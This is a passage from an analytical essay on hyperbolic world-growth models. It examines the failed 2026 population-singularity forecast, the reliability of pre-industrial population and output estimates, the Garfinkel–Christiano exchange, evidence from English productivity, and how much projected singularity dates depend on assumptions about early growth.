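The best-known forecast from this kind of model was that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. It came from a curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko notes, but the curve was a serious fit to the data. When the day came, Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), a Polish news report, gave the world population as about 8.3 billion.

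The forecast had visibly failed before 2026, but when it began to fail depends on whether we look at population or its growth rate. The next table shows both, calculated from the published curve. The actual figures come from Roodman's population series, except those for 2026, which come from UN projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
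|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 | about 270 | 0.8 |

According to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The curve's growth rate overtook the actual rate in the mid-1970s. Population had grown faster than the curve until then, so it was still above the curve, which took almost 20 more years to catch up. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the crossing to about 1993, which agrees with the calculation here.

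The forecast therefore looked accurate for nearly two decades to anyone comparing population totals, even though its central claim, that growth keeps accelerating, was already false. A plot of GWP levels can hide a slowdown in the same way, but growth rates over successive periods show it much sooner.

Population could not have followed the curve to infinity, so missing the final date is not very informative. The timing of the slowdown is more useful evidence, because growth began slowing when there were only about 3 billion people, decades before the curve would have reached any obvious limit. UN demographers now expect population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of their 2024 projections.

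Later researchers kept the shape of the curve and moved the date of the singularity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts it around 2040 and reports good agreement with data before 2000. Its curve gives 8 billion people in 2010, when the actual population was 6.9 billion, and more than 17 billion in 2026. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date gave a different exponent, between 0.88 and 1.14, so moving the date by twenty years required only a modest change in the curve.

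World population has been below Yakovenko's original curve since 2000, so he modifies the curve to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, the date of his singularity, instead of becoming infinite. The UN's figure for 2025 was already 8.23 billion, and the UN projects 8.30 billion for mid-2026. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but they reached 8.06 billion in 2023 and, at 0.8% growth a year, would also pass his peak during 2026.

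## How well is pre-industrial growth known?

Most of the historical figures for years before 1700 are rough estimates, and many come from a rule for filling gaps, but the tests in the previous section treated them as measurements. The figures are good enough to show that the world economy grew far more slowly before 1700 than it has since 1820, but they can't reliably show whether growth was already speeding up between the spread of farming and 1500, as a power law predicts.

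Total output, income per person and productivity are different quantities. Productivity is how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labor and capital.

### How the long series are made

Roodman's world population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BCE to 1400, and from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1500 onward. Such estimates draw on ancient censuses and on studies of how many people a given form of farming could support. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because authors have copied or adjusted one another's figures for decades.

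Errors in this literature can go uncorrected for a long time. In a 1984 paper, Kenneth Weiss put the human population at half a million for the period from 1 million to 500,000 BCE. Roodman noticed that the paper's figures for area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss about it, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained a mistake.

Income per person is even harder to estimate. For years before 1820, Maddison estimated world averages only for 1 CE, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700. The $400 for 10,000 BCE is his figure for bare subsistence. Of the 24 income figures in Roodman's series up to 1700, five come from Maddison, one is this subsistence assumption, and 18 are interpolations.

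Between two benchmark dates, the interpolation makes income change by a fixed percentage each time population doubles. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population rises from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467, so each doubling of population adds about 2.9% to income. In the next thousand years, population grows but Maddison's income figure falls to $453, so each doubling subtracts about 4.5%. Between 1000 and 1500, each doubling adds 56%. The real relationship is unlikely to have changed this much at exactly those dates.

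Roodman points out that the rule also gets the aftermath of the Black Death, which reached England in 1348, wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose afterwards, but in Roodman's series average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

The table splits the growth of total output in his series into its two parts. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

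| Period | Population (% a year) | Income per person (% a year) | Total output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Until 1000 CE, nearly all economic growth was population growth, so the early GWP figures are only as reliable as the population figures. The acceleration was also far from steady. Output grew about a third as fast in the first millennium CE as in the thousand years before, although the economy was larger.

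Some of the population figures look suspiciously regular. From 4000 to 1000 BCE, they are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at thousand-year intervals. The population almost doubles each time, which suggests a rule of thumb more than measurements.

### DeLong's alternative

DeLong filled the gaps in income differently. He started from Maddison's estimates for 1820 onward, in which each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with another $1,165 of income per person until about the Second World War. He then applied this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates to estimate incomes back to 1 million BCE. The reasoning is Malthusian. If extra output feeds more children, fast population growth is a sign of higher income.

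Roodman doubts that DeLong can apply the relationship to a period when the Malthusian limit still held, because it comes from a period when societies were escaping that limit. DeLong also smoothed the population growth rates by averaging three intervals at a time, so his rate for 1 CE gives the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE as much weight as each of the two neighboring intervals, which are roughly two centuries long.

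Maddison later published estimates for the same early dates, and they contradict DeLong's about when income grew.

| Year | DeLong's method ($ per person) | Maddison ($ per person) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 404 | 467 |
| 1000 | 494 | 453 |
| 1500 | 512 | 566 |

In DeLong's version most of the growth comes before 1000, and in Maddison's all of it comes after. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has since revised his estimates for Western Europe, which raises Roodman's world average for 1500 from $566 to $625. Roodman still used Maddison's 2010 figures as his foundation because the project's updates didn't include new world totals.

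DeLong also published a version that quadruples growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods that ordinary statistics miss. That adds about 0.7% a year, more than the whole growth rate before 1820. Because the adjustment applies only to the modern period, it makes the Industrial Revolution look sharper than the underlying figures do. Roodman rejects it because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. AI Impacts also used the unadjusted version.

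### Errors in levels and errors in growth

HYDE, a database of past population and land use, has error ranges for its population estimates of 1% either way in 2000, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE, which taken literally puts the lower bound for that date at zero people. There is no stated probability that the true population falls inside these ranges.

If every early figure were too high by the same proportion, say 50%, the growth rates between them would still be correct. The rates are wrong when the proportional errors at two neighboring dates differ. The next table shows how changing only the figure for 1 CE affects population growth rates.

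| Population in 1 CE | Growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE (% a year) | Growth, 1–1500 CE (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 million (75% lower) | 0.024 | 0.156 |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| 252 million (50% higher) | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 294 million (75% higher) | 0.043 | 0.027 |

With the standard estimate of population in 1 CE, growth speeds up after that date. If the population was 50% larger, which is well within HYDE's range, growth slows down slightly. The first column changes less than the second because it spreads the same error over 10,000 years instead of 1,500.

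Growth rates over short intervals are even more sensitive to errors in GWP estimates. For example, a hindcast from 1600 has to reproduce a fourfold rise in GWP growth after 1700. If true GWP in 1700 was 10% higher than Roodman's figure, growth only doubled. If it was 10% lower, growth rose almost thirtyfold, because the economy would have barely grown in the seventeenth century. HYDE's uncertainty range for population alone in 1700 is 25%.

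Roodman tested his model against data errors. He lowered every GWP figure by an amount based on HYDE's range, from 63% in 10,000 BCE to 1% in the most recent years, then raised the figures in the same way. His estimate of B moved only from 0.55 to 0.49 in one test and 0.62 in the other. When both series ended in 2000, switching to DeLong's data changed the estimate from about 0.60 to 0.52. He also gives the earliest observations about a third the weight of modern ones.

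These checks support the claim that growth has risen with the size of the economy over the 12,000 years as a whole. That claim depends mostly on the contrast between ancient and modern times. But the first check moves neighboring figures in the same direction by similar amounts, which leaves the series as smooth as before, so it doesn't test the case in the table, where one figure is wrong and the next is right.

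### How interpolation can create a pattern

Suppose a historian has population estimates for 1 CE and 1000 and draws a smooth curve between them to supply a figure for each century. The figures then show ten intervals of steady growth, although the two estimates are evidence only of the total growth over the whole period. A statistical model fitted to these figures will underestimate how erratic growth was and overstate its own precision. If the historian bent the curve upward because he believed that progress sped up, a model of accelerating growth will fit the figures very well because they reflect his belief.

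Roodman takes only the error ranges from HYDE because he thinks its early population figures mostly interpolate McEvedy and Jones and similar sources. He warns that such imputed values add "spurious information content". His own interpolated incomes have the same weakness, but the effect is small before 1 CE, where his interpolation rule makes GWP grow about 1.04 times as fast as population. Any pattern in that part of the series therefore comes from the population estimates.

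Comparing separate continents would provide more independent evidence, since their economies developed separately until about 1500. Roodman decided that the data were inadequate for this comparison. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, so fitting a model to Eurasia alone changes little, and the series for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain.

### Garfinkel's review

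Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, assessed the evidence for early acceleration. He tested the claim that the growth rate of total output rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. This is the power law with B = 1, as in Kremer's simplest model. He also considered the alternative that the growth rate rose in a single step during the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

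He began with the familiar population series. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman uses the same source for those dates, so his estimates have the same problem.

Garfinkel then examined several recent archaeological datasets that he believed no economist had analyzed, along with a population series for China. Some of the archaeological data come from radiocarbon dating, which gives the age of organic remains such as charcoal and bone. Researchers infer that more people lived in a region during periods that left more remains. These records often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, at different times in different places.

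He found very little support for steady acceleration. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but there was almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend, and a one-time transition fitted the evidence at least as well. The best-grounded datasets were "at least weakly in tension" with the accelerating pattern. He concluded that we are largely ignorant of growth rates before the modern era. He presented the review as informal and expected Alex Lintz's more rigorous analysis of the archaeological data, then under way, to replace much of it.

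### The replies

The most detailed reply came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted the main point about the data. As the table above shows, a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for 1 CE would be enough to undo the apparent speed-up after that date, and he thought the real error could easily be twofold or more.

But he concluded that if the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, they can't count against acceleration either, and the slow growth of that period was one of the main pieces of evidence against it. The remaining data show very slow growth in the distant past and clear acceleration after 1500, and both fit a continuous speeding up. He thought that losing this one period was a reason to be less certain, but that it had little effect on which view is more likely.

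Christiano also distrusted the radiocarbon evidence. When people change how they live and what they make, the remains they leave behind change too, so a jump in dated remains may not reflect a jump in population. He added that a model with continuous acceleration and random shocks produces bursts of growth in individual simulations, so a burst in one region is weak evidence of a real break. He expected only the Chinese series to be informative on its own. He predicted that Roodman's model would fit it better than a few separate exponential curves would, once both allowed for measurement error, but he didn't report running that test.

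Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano, but objected that the review had tested too narrow a claim. Growth can accelerate toward a singularity with any B above zero, and his own estimate is 0.55. GWP rose about 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. With B at 1, the growth rate should have risen 49-fold as well, but with B at 0.55, only about 8.5-fold, so data that rule out a B of 1 may be compatible with 0.55. He also argued that nobody can say how badly a curve fits without an explicit model of the errors. He was open to the idea that growth sped up in episodes, and he admitted that with data this poor, elaborate statistics may not offer more insight than verbal argument.

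Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes. His best guess is that the past data are a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but he says he is far from confident.

Neither Garfinkel nor Christiano thinks the figures before 1500 can settle the question. Garfinkel concludes that this leaves acceleration without support, while Christiano falls back on what he already considered likely. Christiano's point about discarding evidence evenly is right, but it also means that the middle of the series contributes very little to the good fit of a power law over 12,000 years.

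### England, the best-documented case

England's wage, population and land-rent records go back to the thirteenth century, yet economic historians still disagree about when its growth began. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) reconstructed British GDP per person from 1270 and found slow but steady growth from the start. Gregory Clark instead estimated productivity by averaging changes in wages, land rents and returns on capital after adjusting for prices. In his series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

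Clark said that unless the swings in his series were measurement error, they implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy. The 2010 version also contains a mistake, which he later corrected, that creates a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Broadberry and colleagues estimate a substantially smaller population for thirteenth-century England than Clark does, and the estimates converge only gradually.

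Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. In their simplest model, land is fixed and employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output. The real wage is then

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the daily wage after adjusting for prices, A is productivity, Z is land and L is labor. When population falls, each remaining worker has more land and wages rise, even if productivity hasn't changed. To find productivity, the economists need to know how strong this effect is, which depends on α.

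Economists can use the Black Death to estimate how population affects wages because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. The rise in wages that followed therefore mainly reflects the shortage of workers. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down. They estimate α at 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62%. Any wage change that population doesn't explain must then come from productivity.

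England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown over those three centuries, wages would have been higher at the same population. After 1630, population and wages began to rise together, which they couldn't have done without productivity growth.

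The model estimates the date of one change in the growth rate between 1550 and 1800, in addition to a change in 1810. The most likely date is 1600 in both the simple model and more elaborate versions. But the simple model gives only a 60% probability that the change came before 1640 and 73% before 1680, so the date is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests.

The estimated growth rates depend on what else the model includes. The table gives productivity growth in percent per decade, with 95% ranges in brackets.

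| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 9) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital and population responses | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| Land also becomes less important after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. With coal and steam, producing energy no longer took large areas of land, so population growth pushed wages down less than before. On this account, much of what the simpler models count as faster productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution happened because land limited production less. Total output grew equally fast on either account, so how sharply productivity sped up depends on how economists define productivity.

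The published rates also changed between drafts, though the starting date stayed at 1600. The March 2021 abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% a decade for 1600 to 1810. A 2023 draft gave 3% for 1600 to 1760 and 6% afterwards, and the final version gave 2% and 5%.

Steady growth in GDP per person from 1270 is compatible with zero productivity growth before 1600 because the two measure different things. People can raise their yearly income by working more days, for example. In one estimate that Bouscasse and colleagues use, days worked fell after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century and then climbed well above the old level. Including this estimate raises their figure for productivity growth after 1600 somewhat, to 3% and then 6% a decade, but doesn't change the date when growth begins. Between 1730 and 1800, by contrast,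 productivity rose while real wages fell slightly, because the population was growing fast.

In Roodman's French series, by contrast, income per person fell from $1,853 in 1400 to $1,748 in 1700, in 2011 dollars. By 1820 it was $1,867, just above its 1400 level.

### What the English record says about acceleration

Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 is too imprecise to contradict Kremer's theory, which requires slow but positive progress. World population grew about 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. They calculate that this would require productivity growth of only 0.4% a decade, and their range for England before 1600 includes both 0.4% and zero.

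The sequence of 0%, 2% and 5% a decade doesn't show whether growth rose in steps or gradually, because the model holds average growth constant between break dates and so can only produce steps. After 1600, the simple version gives average growth of 3.2% a decade up to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, which looks more like a gradual rise.

The English evidence counts against Kremer's assumption that population adjusts immediately, which lets him use population as a measure of technology. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its losses after a plague, depending on how they treat days worked. Such a delay hardly matters over several thousand years, but it makes population growth a poor guide to technological progress over a single century. A good guide matters most for a hindcast in the decades just before the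 Industrial Revolution.

England also had only about 1% of the world's people in the early eighteenth century. Its records can help date the start of growth in a leading economy, but they barely narrow the range of estimates for world output in 1600 or 1700. Those estimates still depend on how many people lived in Asia and how much they produced.

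## How much does the assumed pre-industrial growth rate change the projection?

A lower assumed growth rate for 1700 brings the projected singularity closer. If total output was growing 0.5% a year in 1700 and 3% a year in 2019, a power law that connects the two rates reaches its singularity 97 years after 2019. If output was growing 0.2% a year in 1700, the singularity comes 64 years after 2019. But neither curve reproduces the history in between, because both take far longer than 319 years to grow from the 1700 economy to the 2019 economy.

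Unless otherwise noted, the calculations in this section use the power law without shocks. Growth rates are for total output. In Roodman's series, GWP was $397 billion in 1700 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, about 185 times as large. It grew 2.9% between 2018 and 2019, rounded to 3% in the calculations.

With both sizes fixed, the power law must match three facts: the growth rate in 1700, the growth rate in 2019 and the 319 years between them. It has only two adjustable constants, s and B, so in general it can match two of these facts, and the third is a test.

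### Matching the two growth rates

Since the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, the two rates and the two sizes determine B:

B = ln(g₁/g₀) / ln(Y₁/Y₀)

Here g₀ and Y₀ are the growth rate and GWP in 1700, and g₁ and Y₁ are those in 2019. In a power law 1/g falls by B each year, so the time between the two points is

(1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / B

Suppose growth in 1700 was 0.5% a year. Growth then has to rise sixfold, to 3%, while the economy grows 185-fold, so B is ln 6 / ln 185 = 1.79/5.22, or 0.34. Since 1/g falls by B each year, it takes 486 years to fall from 200 to 33.3. An economy that followed this curve from 1700 would therefore reach its actual 2019 size in about 2186.

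The next table repeats the calculation for other starting rates. In the last column, a forecaster takes B from the calibration but starts from the actual economy of 2019, growing at 3%.

| Growth in 1700 (% a year) | B | Years to reach 2019's size (actual: 319) | GWP the curve gives for 2019 ($ trillion; actual: 73.6) | Years from 2019 to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1,484 | 0.57 | 51 |
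| 0.2 | 0.52 | 900 | 0.86 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 680 | 1.4 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 486 | 4.0 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 317 | 78 | 158 |

The hindcast matches the economy's actual size in 2019 only if the starting growth rate is about 1% a year. In Roodman's series, GWP grew 0.13% a year in the century before 1700 and 0.52% a year in the 120 years after it, both below the required 1%. With a starting rate of 0.2%, the hindcast gives $860 billion for 2019, a size the real economy had passed before 1850.

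Slow growth in the past hastens the projected explosion because the present is the same in every row. The lower the early rate, the more growth must have sped up as the economy expanded, and the power law projects that sensitivity forward. Combining the formula for B with 1/(B × g), the wait for the singularity is

ln(Y₁/Y₀) / (g₁ × ln(g₁/g₀))

The early rate appears only inside a logarithm, so raising it tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, roughly triples the wait. The modern rate has a stronger effect. If growth was 0.5% in 1700, changing the 2019 rate from 3% to 2.5% lengthens the wait from 97 years to 130, and changing it to 3.5% shortens the wait to 77. But economists know the modern rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, while plausible values for the early rate differ by a factor of four or more.

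Within that range, the starting rate determines whether the model predicts explosive growth this century. On each of these curves, growth passes 30% a year after nine-tenths of the wait, which is about 2077 for a starting rate of 0.2% and about 2106 for 0.5%. Growth passes 30% before 2100 only if it was below roughly 0.43% in 1700, which is between the average rates for the periods just before and just after 1700.

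Estimates of B from much longer records imply slow early growth. AI Impacts found that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the absolute annual increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. With 3% growth in 2019, those values imply growth of between 0.06% and 0.22% in 1700, a range that includes the seventeenth-century average. A power law can therefore reproduce both the slow growth of the seventeenth century and the fast growth of today, but not how long the change between them took.

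### Where the extra centuries come from

The actual growth rate rose well above 3% in the middle of the twentieth century and then came back down, rather than climbing steadily toward 3%. The table below divides the 319 years into four stages and shows how long each stage takes on the curves calibrated to match both growth rates.

| Stage | Actual years | Curve starting at 0.2% | Curve starting at 0.5% |
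|---|---|---|---|
| $397 billion to $741 billion (1700–1820) | 120 | 267 | 112 |
| $741 billion to $2.8 trillion (1820–1913) | 93 | 345 | 171 |
| $2.8 trillion to $13.8 trillion (1913–1970) | 57 | 199 | 127 |
| $13.8 trillion to $73.6 trillion (1970–2019) | 49 | 89 | 76 |
| Total | 319 | 900 | 486 |

The curve starting at 0.5% roughly matches the first stage, because growth actually averaged 0.52% over those years. It then falls behind in every later stage. The actual economy grew fivefold in the 57 years from 1913 to 1970, despite two world wars and a depression, while the curve takes more than twice as long to grow by the same amount.

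No positive value of B can fix this. If growth depends only on size and rises with it, an economy that grows 3% at $73.6 trillion must have grown more slowly at every smaller size. The actual economy grew about 5% a year in the 1960s, when it was less than a fifth as large. Growth was above 3% in every decade from the 1950s through the 2000s, so the mismatch isn't limited to a few unusual years that random shocks or measurement error could explain.

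### Matching the calendar

The second way to calibrate the model is to keep the early rate, both sizes and the 319 years, and let the model determine growth in 2019. B must then satisfy

[1 − (Y₀/Y₁)^B] / (B × g₀) = 319

This equation has no simple solution for B, but a computer can find one by trial and error.

| Growth in 1700 (% a year) | B | Growth the curve gives for 2019 (% a year) | Time from 2019 to the singularity |
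|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.57 | about 720 | about a month |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 69 | 1.4 years |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 22 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 11.5 | 15 years |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 4.7 | 61 years |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 163 years |

The economy now reaches $73.6 trillion in the right year, but for most starting rates it is growing far too fast when it gets there. Starting from 0.2%, GWP is only $2.4 trillion in 2000, about a fifteenth of the true figure, and has to grow thirtyfold in the next 19 years.

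The singularity dates in the upper rows mostly reflect the year in which the calibration ends. If growth starts slowly, nearly all of it has to come at the end, and a power law can produce that pattern only if the singularity lies just beyond the final data point. A calibration from 1700 to 1950 with the same 0.2% starting rate would have put the singularity in 1951.

The 0.5% row assumes a rate close to the average for 1700–1820. Its curve stays within about 25% of Roodman's GWP figures for 1820, 1870, 1913 and 1950, so a forecaster in 1950 would have had good reason to trust it. It then misses most of the postwar boom, giving only half of actual GWP in 2000. To catch up by 2019, it quadruples in 19 years, while actual GWP doubled. For 2026 it gives growth of about 22%, compared with the UN's projection of 2.5%.

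The remaining option is to match the 319 years and the 3% growth in 2019, and let the model determine the early rate. That gives a growth rate of 0.99% in 1700 and a singularity in about 2176. But the curve grows far too fast at first. It puts GWP at about $1.6 trillion in 1820, more than twice Roodman's figure, and at nearly three times his figure in 1870. In 1950 it is still two and a half times too high. The curve returns to the right level in 2019 only because it grows too slowly during the postwar boom.

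So the same equation gives a singularity in 2116, 2033 or 2176, depending on which of the three facts it leaves unmatched. The first two dates assume 0.5% growth in 1700. Roodman warns of this kind of problem when he introduces his one-variable model, saying it may fail to reproduce both the long near-stasis and the takeoff.

### Starting in another century

The starting date matters mainly because it determines which growth rate goes into the calculation. The model in the table is calibrated to match both growth rates, using the average in Roodman's series for roughly the century before or after each starting date.

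| Start | Period used for the early rate | Early rate (% a year) | Years to reach 2019's size | Years available | Years from 2019 to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 1400–1500 | 0.37 | 680 | 619 | 94 |
| 1600 | 1500–1600 | 0.24 | 800 | 419 | 71 |
| 1600 | 1600–1700 | 0.13 | 1,280 | 419 | 56 |
| 1700 | 1600–1700 | 0.13 | 1,250 | 319 | 55 |
| 1700 | 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 470 | 319 | 99 |
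| 1750 | 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 450 | 269 | 94 |

With the average growth rate for the seventeenth century, starting in 1600 or 1700 changes the projected singularity by only a year. But for a start in 1700, that rate puts the singularity 55 years away, while the average for the period after 1700 puts it 99 years away. Neither rate is obviously the wrong choice, because both periods border the starting date.

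An earlier starting date doesn't always mean a slower starting growth rate. Davidson dates the first growth above 0.3% to 1400, but in the same series growth then fell in each of the next two centuries before rising again after 1700. A curve starting in 1400 comes closer than the others to matching the historical timing. This is weak support for the model, because the 1400 figure depends on an interpolated income and because part of the growth in the next century was recovery from the Black Death. Even this curve gives only $18 trillion for 2019, about a quarter of the true figure.

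The series has no figure for 1750, so a model run starting that year has to use the average growth rate for 1700–1820. If growth was steady over those 120 years, GWP in 1750 was about $515 billion. But if growth was 0.3% a year until 1750, it must have been about 0.68% a year from then until 1820 to reach the same total. Maddison's benchmarks are compatible with both rates, but using 0.3% for 1750 puts the singularity 73 years after 2019, while using 0.68% puts it 114 years after.

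A modest error in a single GWP estimate can matter almost as much. If true GWP in 1700 was 10% below Roodman's figure, the economy grew only 0.02% a year in the seventeenth century, and a calibration with that rate puts the singularity 36 years after 2019. If it was 10% above his figure, growth was 0.22% a year and the singularity is 66 years after 2019. The error affects the result almost entirely through the growth rate, which analysts calculate from two uncertain GWP estimates. With the early rate held at 0.5%, lowering GWP in 1700 by 10% moves the singularity by only two years.

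### What random shocks add

The growth curve without random shocks follows a single path, so if it reaches 2019's gross world product centuries late, it contradicts the historical record. Roodman's version includes random shocks, and a run of favorable ones can bring the takeoff forward. That makes the actual history possible under the model but doesn't make it likely.

If his preferred estimates are exact, his formulas imply that a path starting from actual GWP in 1700 has about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding the real economy by 2019, including paths that have already exploded. The median path reaches about $2.5 trillion in 2019, a level the real economy passed shortly before the First World War. The estimates draw on data through 2019, so the low probability is not caused by leaving out the Industrial Revolution.

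Shocks also turn one singularity date into a range. Starting the model in 1700 puts the middle 90% of dates between about 2060 and 2410. Starting it in 2019 narrows that range to about 2039 to 2059, because the model is already close to its singularity and shocks have little time to build up.

But the date may be less certain than the narrow range suggests. Roodman notes that his simulated futures don't allow for uncertainty about the model's structure, and the fitted equation already overstates current growth.

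### Roodman's robustness checks

Roodman's estimated singularity dates are much less sensitive to the early data than the two-point calibrations are. The table lists his main checks. Unless otherwise stated in the first column, the data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950.

| Data used | B | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 0.55 | 2047 |
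| Early GWP figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early GWP figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Yearly data after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Data from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Data from 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Data ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's data ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Lowering or raising the early figures moves the date by only three or four years. Part of this stability is a real advantage of fitting the curve to many observations. Roodman uses 35, spread over 12,000 years, so no single pair determines B, and an error in the GWP figure for 1700 affects the result less than it would in a two-point calibration.

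The other reason is that the test moves neighboring figures together, so it changes growth rates very little. It changes seventeenth-century growth from 0.13% a year to 0.16% or 0.10%, whereas a 10% error in the 1700 figure alone would change it to 0.22% or 0.02%.

The same adjustment moves the singularity in the two-point calibration from 1700 from 55 years after 2019 to 62 years if the early figures are lowered, or 48 if they are raised. Lowering them makes early growth faster and delays the singularity, as it does in Roodman's results. His test shows that the date doesn't depend much on whether early economies were all larger or all smaller than the series indicates.

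Switching to DeLong's data changes the early income estimates but barely changes the population estimates, because both series draw on the same historical atlas. The two series are therefore not independent evidence about the period before 1000 CE, when nearly all growth was population growth.

With DeLong's data, B is lower but the singularity comes sooner. A lower B would delay the singularity if the present growth rate were held fixed, but Roodman estimates s along with B, so the equation's growth rate for the present changes too. Ignoring shocks, the two singularity dates imply growth in 2000 of roughly 5% with Roodman's data and 9% with DeLong's. Actual growth was between 3% and 4% in the decades before and after.

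The choice of observations matters more than the adjustments to the early figures, moving the median date between 2041 and 2073. The latest date comes from using yearly data after 1950 and is also the least precise, with a standard error of 14 years. Roodman prefers one figure per decade so that ordinary booms and slumps don't distort the estimate, but this also leaves less information about the decades in which growth stopped accelerating.

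The growth rates that the fitted equations give for 2019 show why the dates differ so much.

| Data used | Growth the fit gives for 2019 (% a year) | Median singularity | Singularity with growth set to 3% in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 7.1 | 2047 | 2079 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 4.5 | 2073 | 2097 |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 8.5 | 2041 | 2072 |
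| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 5.0 | 2060 | 2083 |

All four fits give growth well above the actual rate, and the fits closest to the actual rate predict the latest singularity dates. The last column keeps each estimate of B but sets growth in 2019 to 3% and leaves out shocks, which delays the singularity by 23 to 32 years. None of Roodman's checks on the data requires the curve to match current growth, so the agreement among the dates near 2047 is weak evidence that the economy is close to a singularity.

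Fitting the model to world population instead of GWP moves the date further than any of these checks does. Starting from the 2019 level, the median is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the delay to the fall in birth rates, which his one-variable model does not predict.

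## Do models with separate stages or changing birth rates reproduce the past better?

Models in which birth rates fall as people get richer can reproduce the slowdown since the 1960s, which a power law with a positive B can't. These models and the other alternatives to the power law are less impressive on the earlier takeoff, because they usually match it only when economists add inputs that the model doesn't explain. Examples are the growth rate in each of several separate stages, an unmeasured rise in the rewards for invention, or a starting point that makes industrialization begin at the right date.

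### Hanson's growth modes

Growth may have jumped a few times from one steady rate to another instead of accelerating smoothly. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted this idea to two million years of world output, calling each steady rate a growth mode. Roodman credits him with being the first to study output instead of population over such a span. In his model, a new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy and grows at its own faster rate. Once it makes up most of the total, the whole economy grows at that rate.

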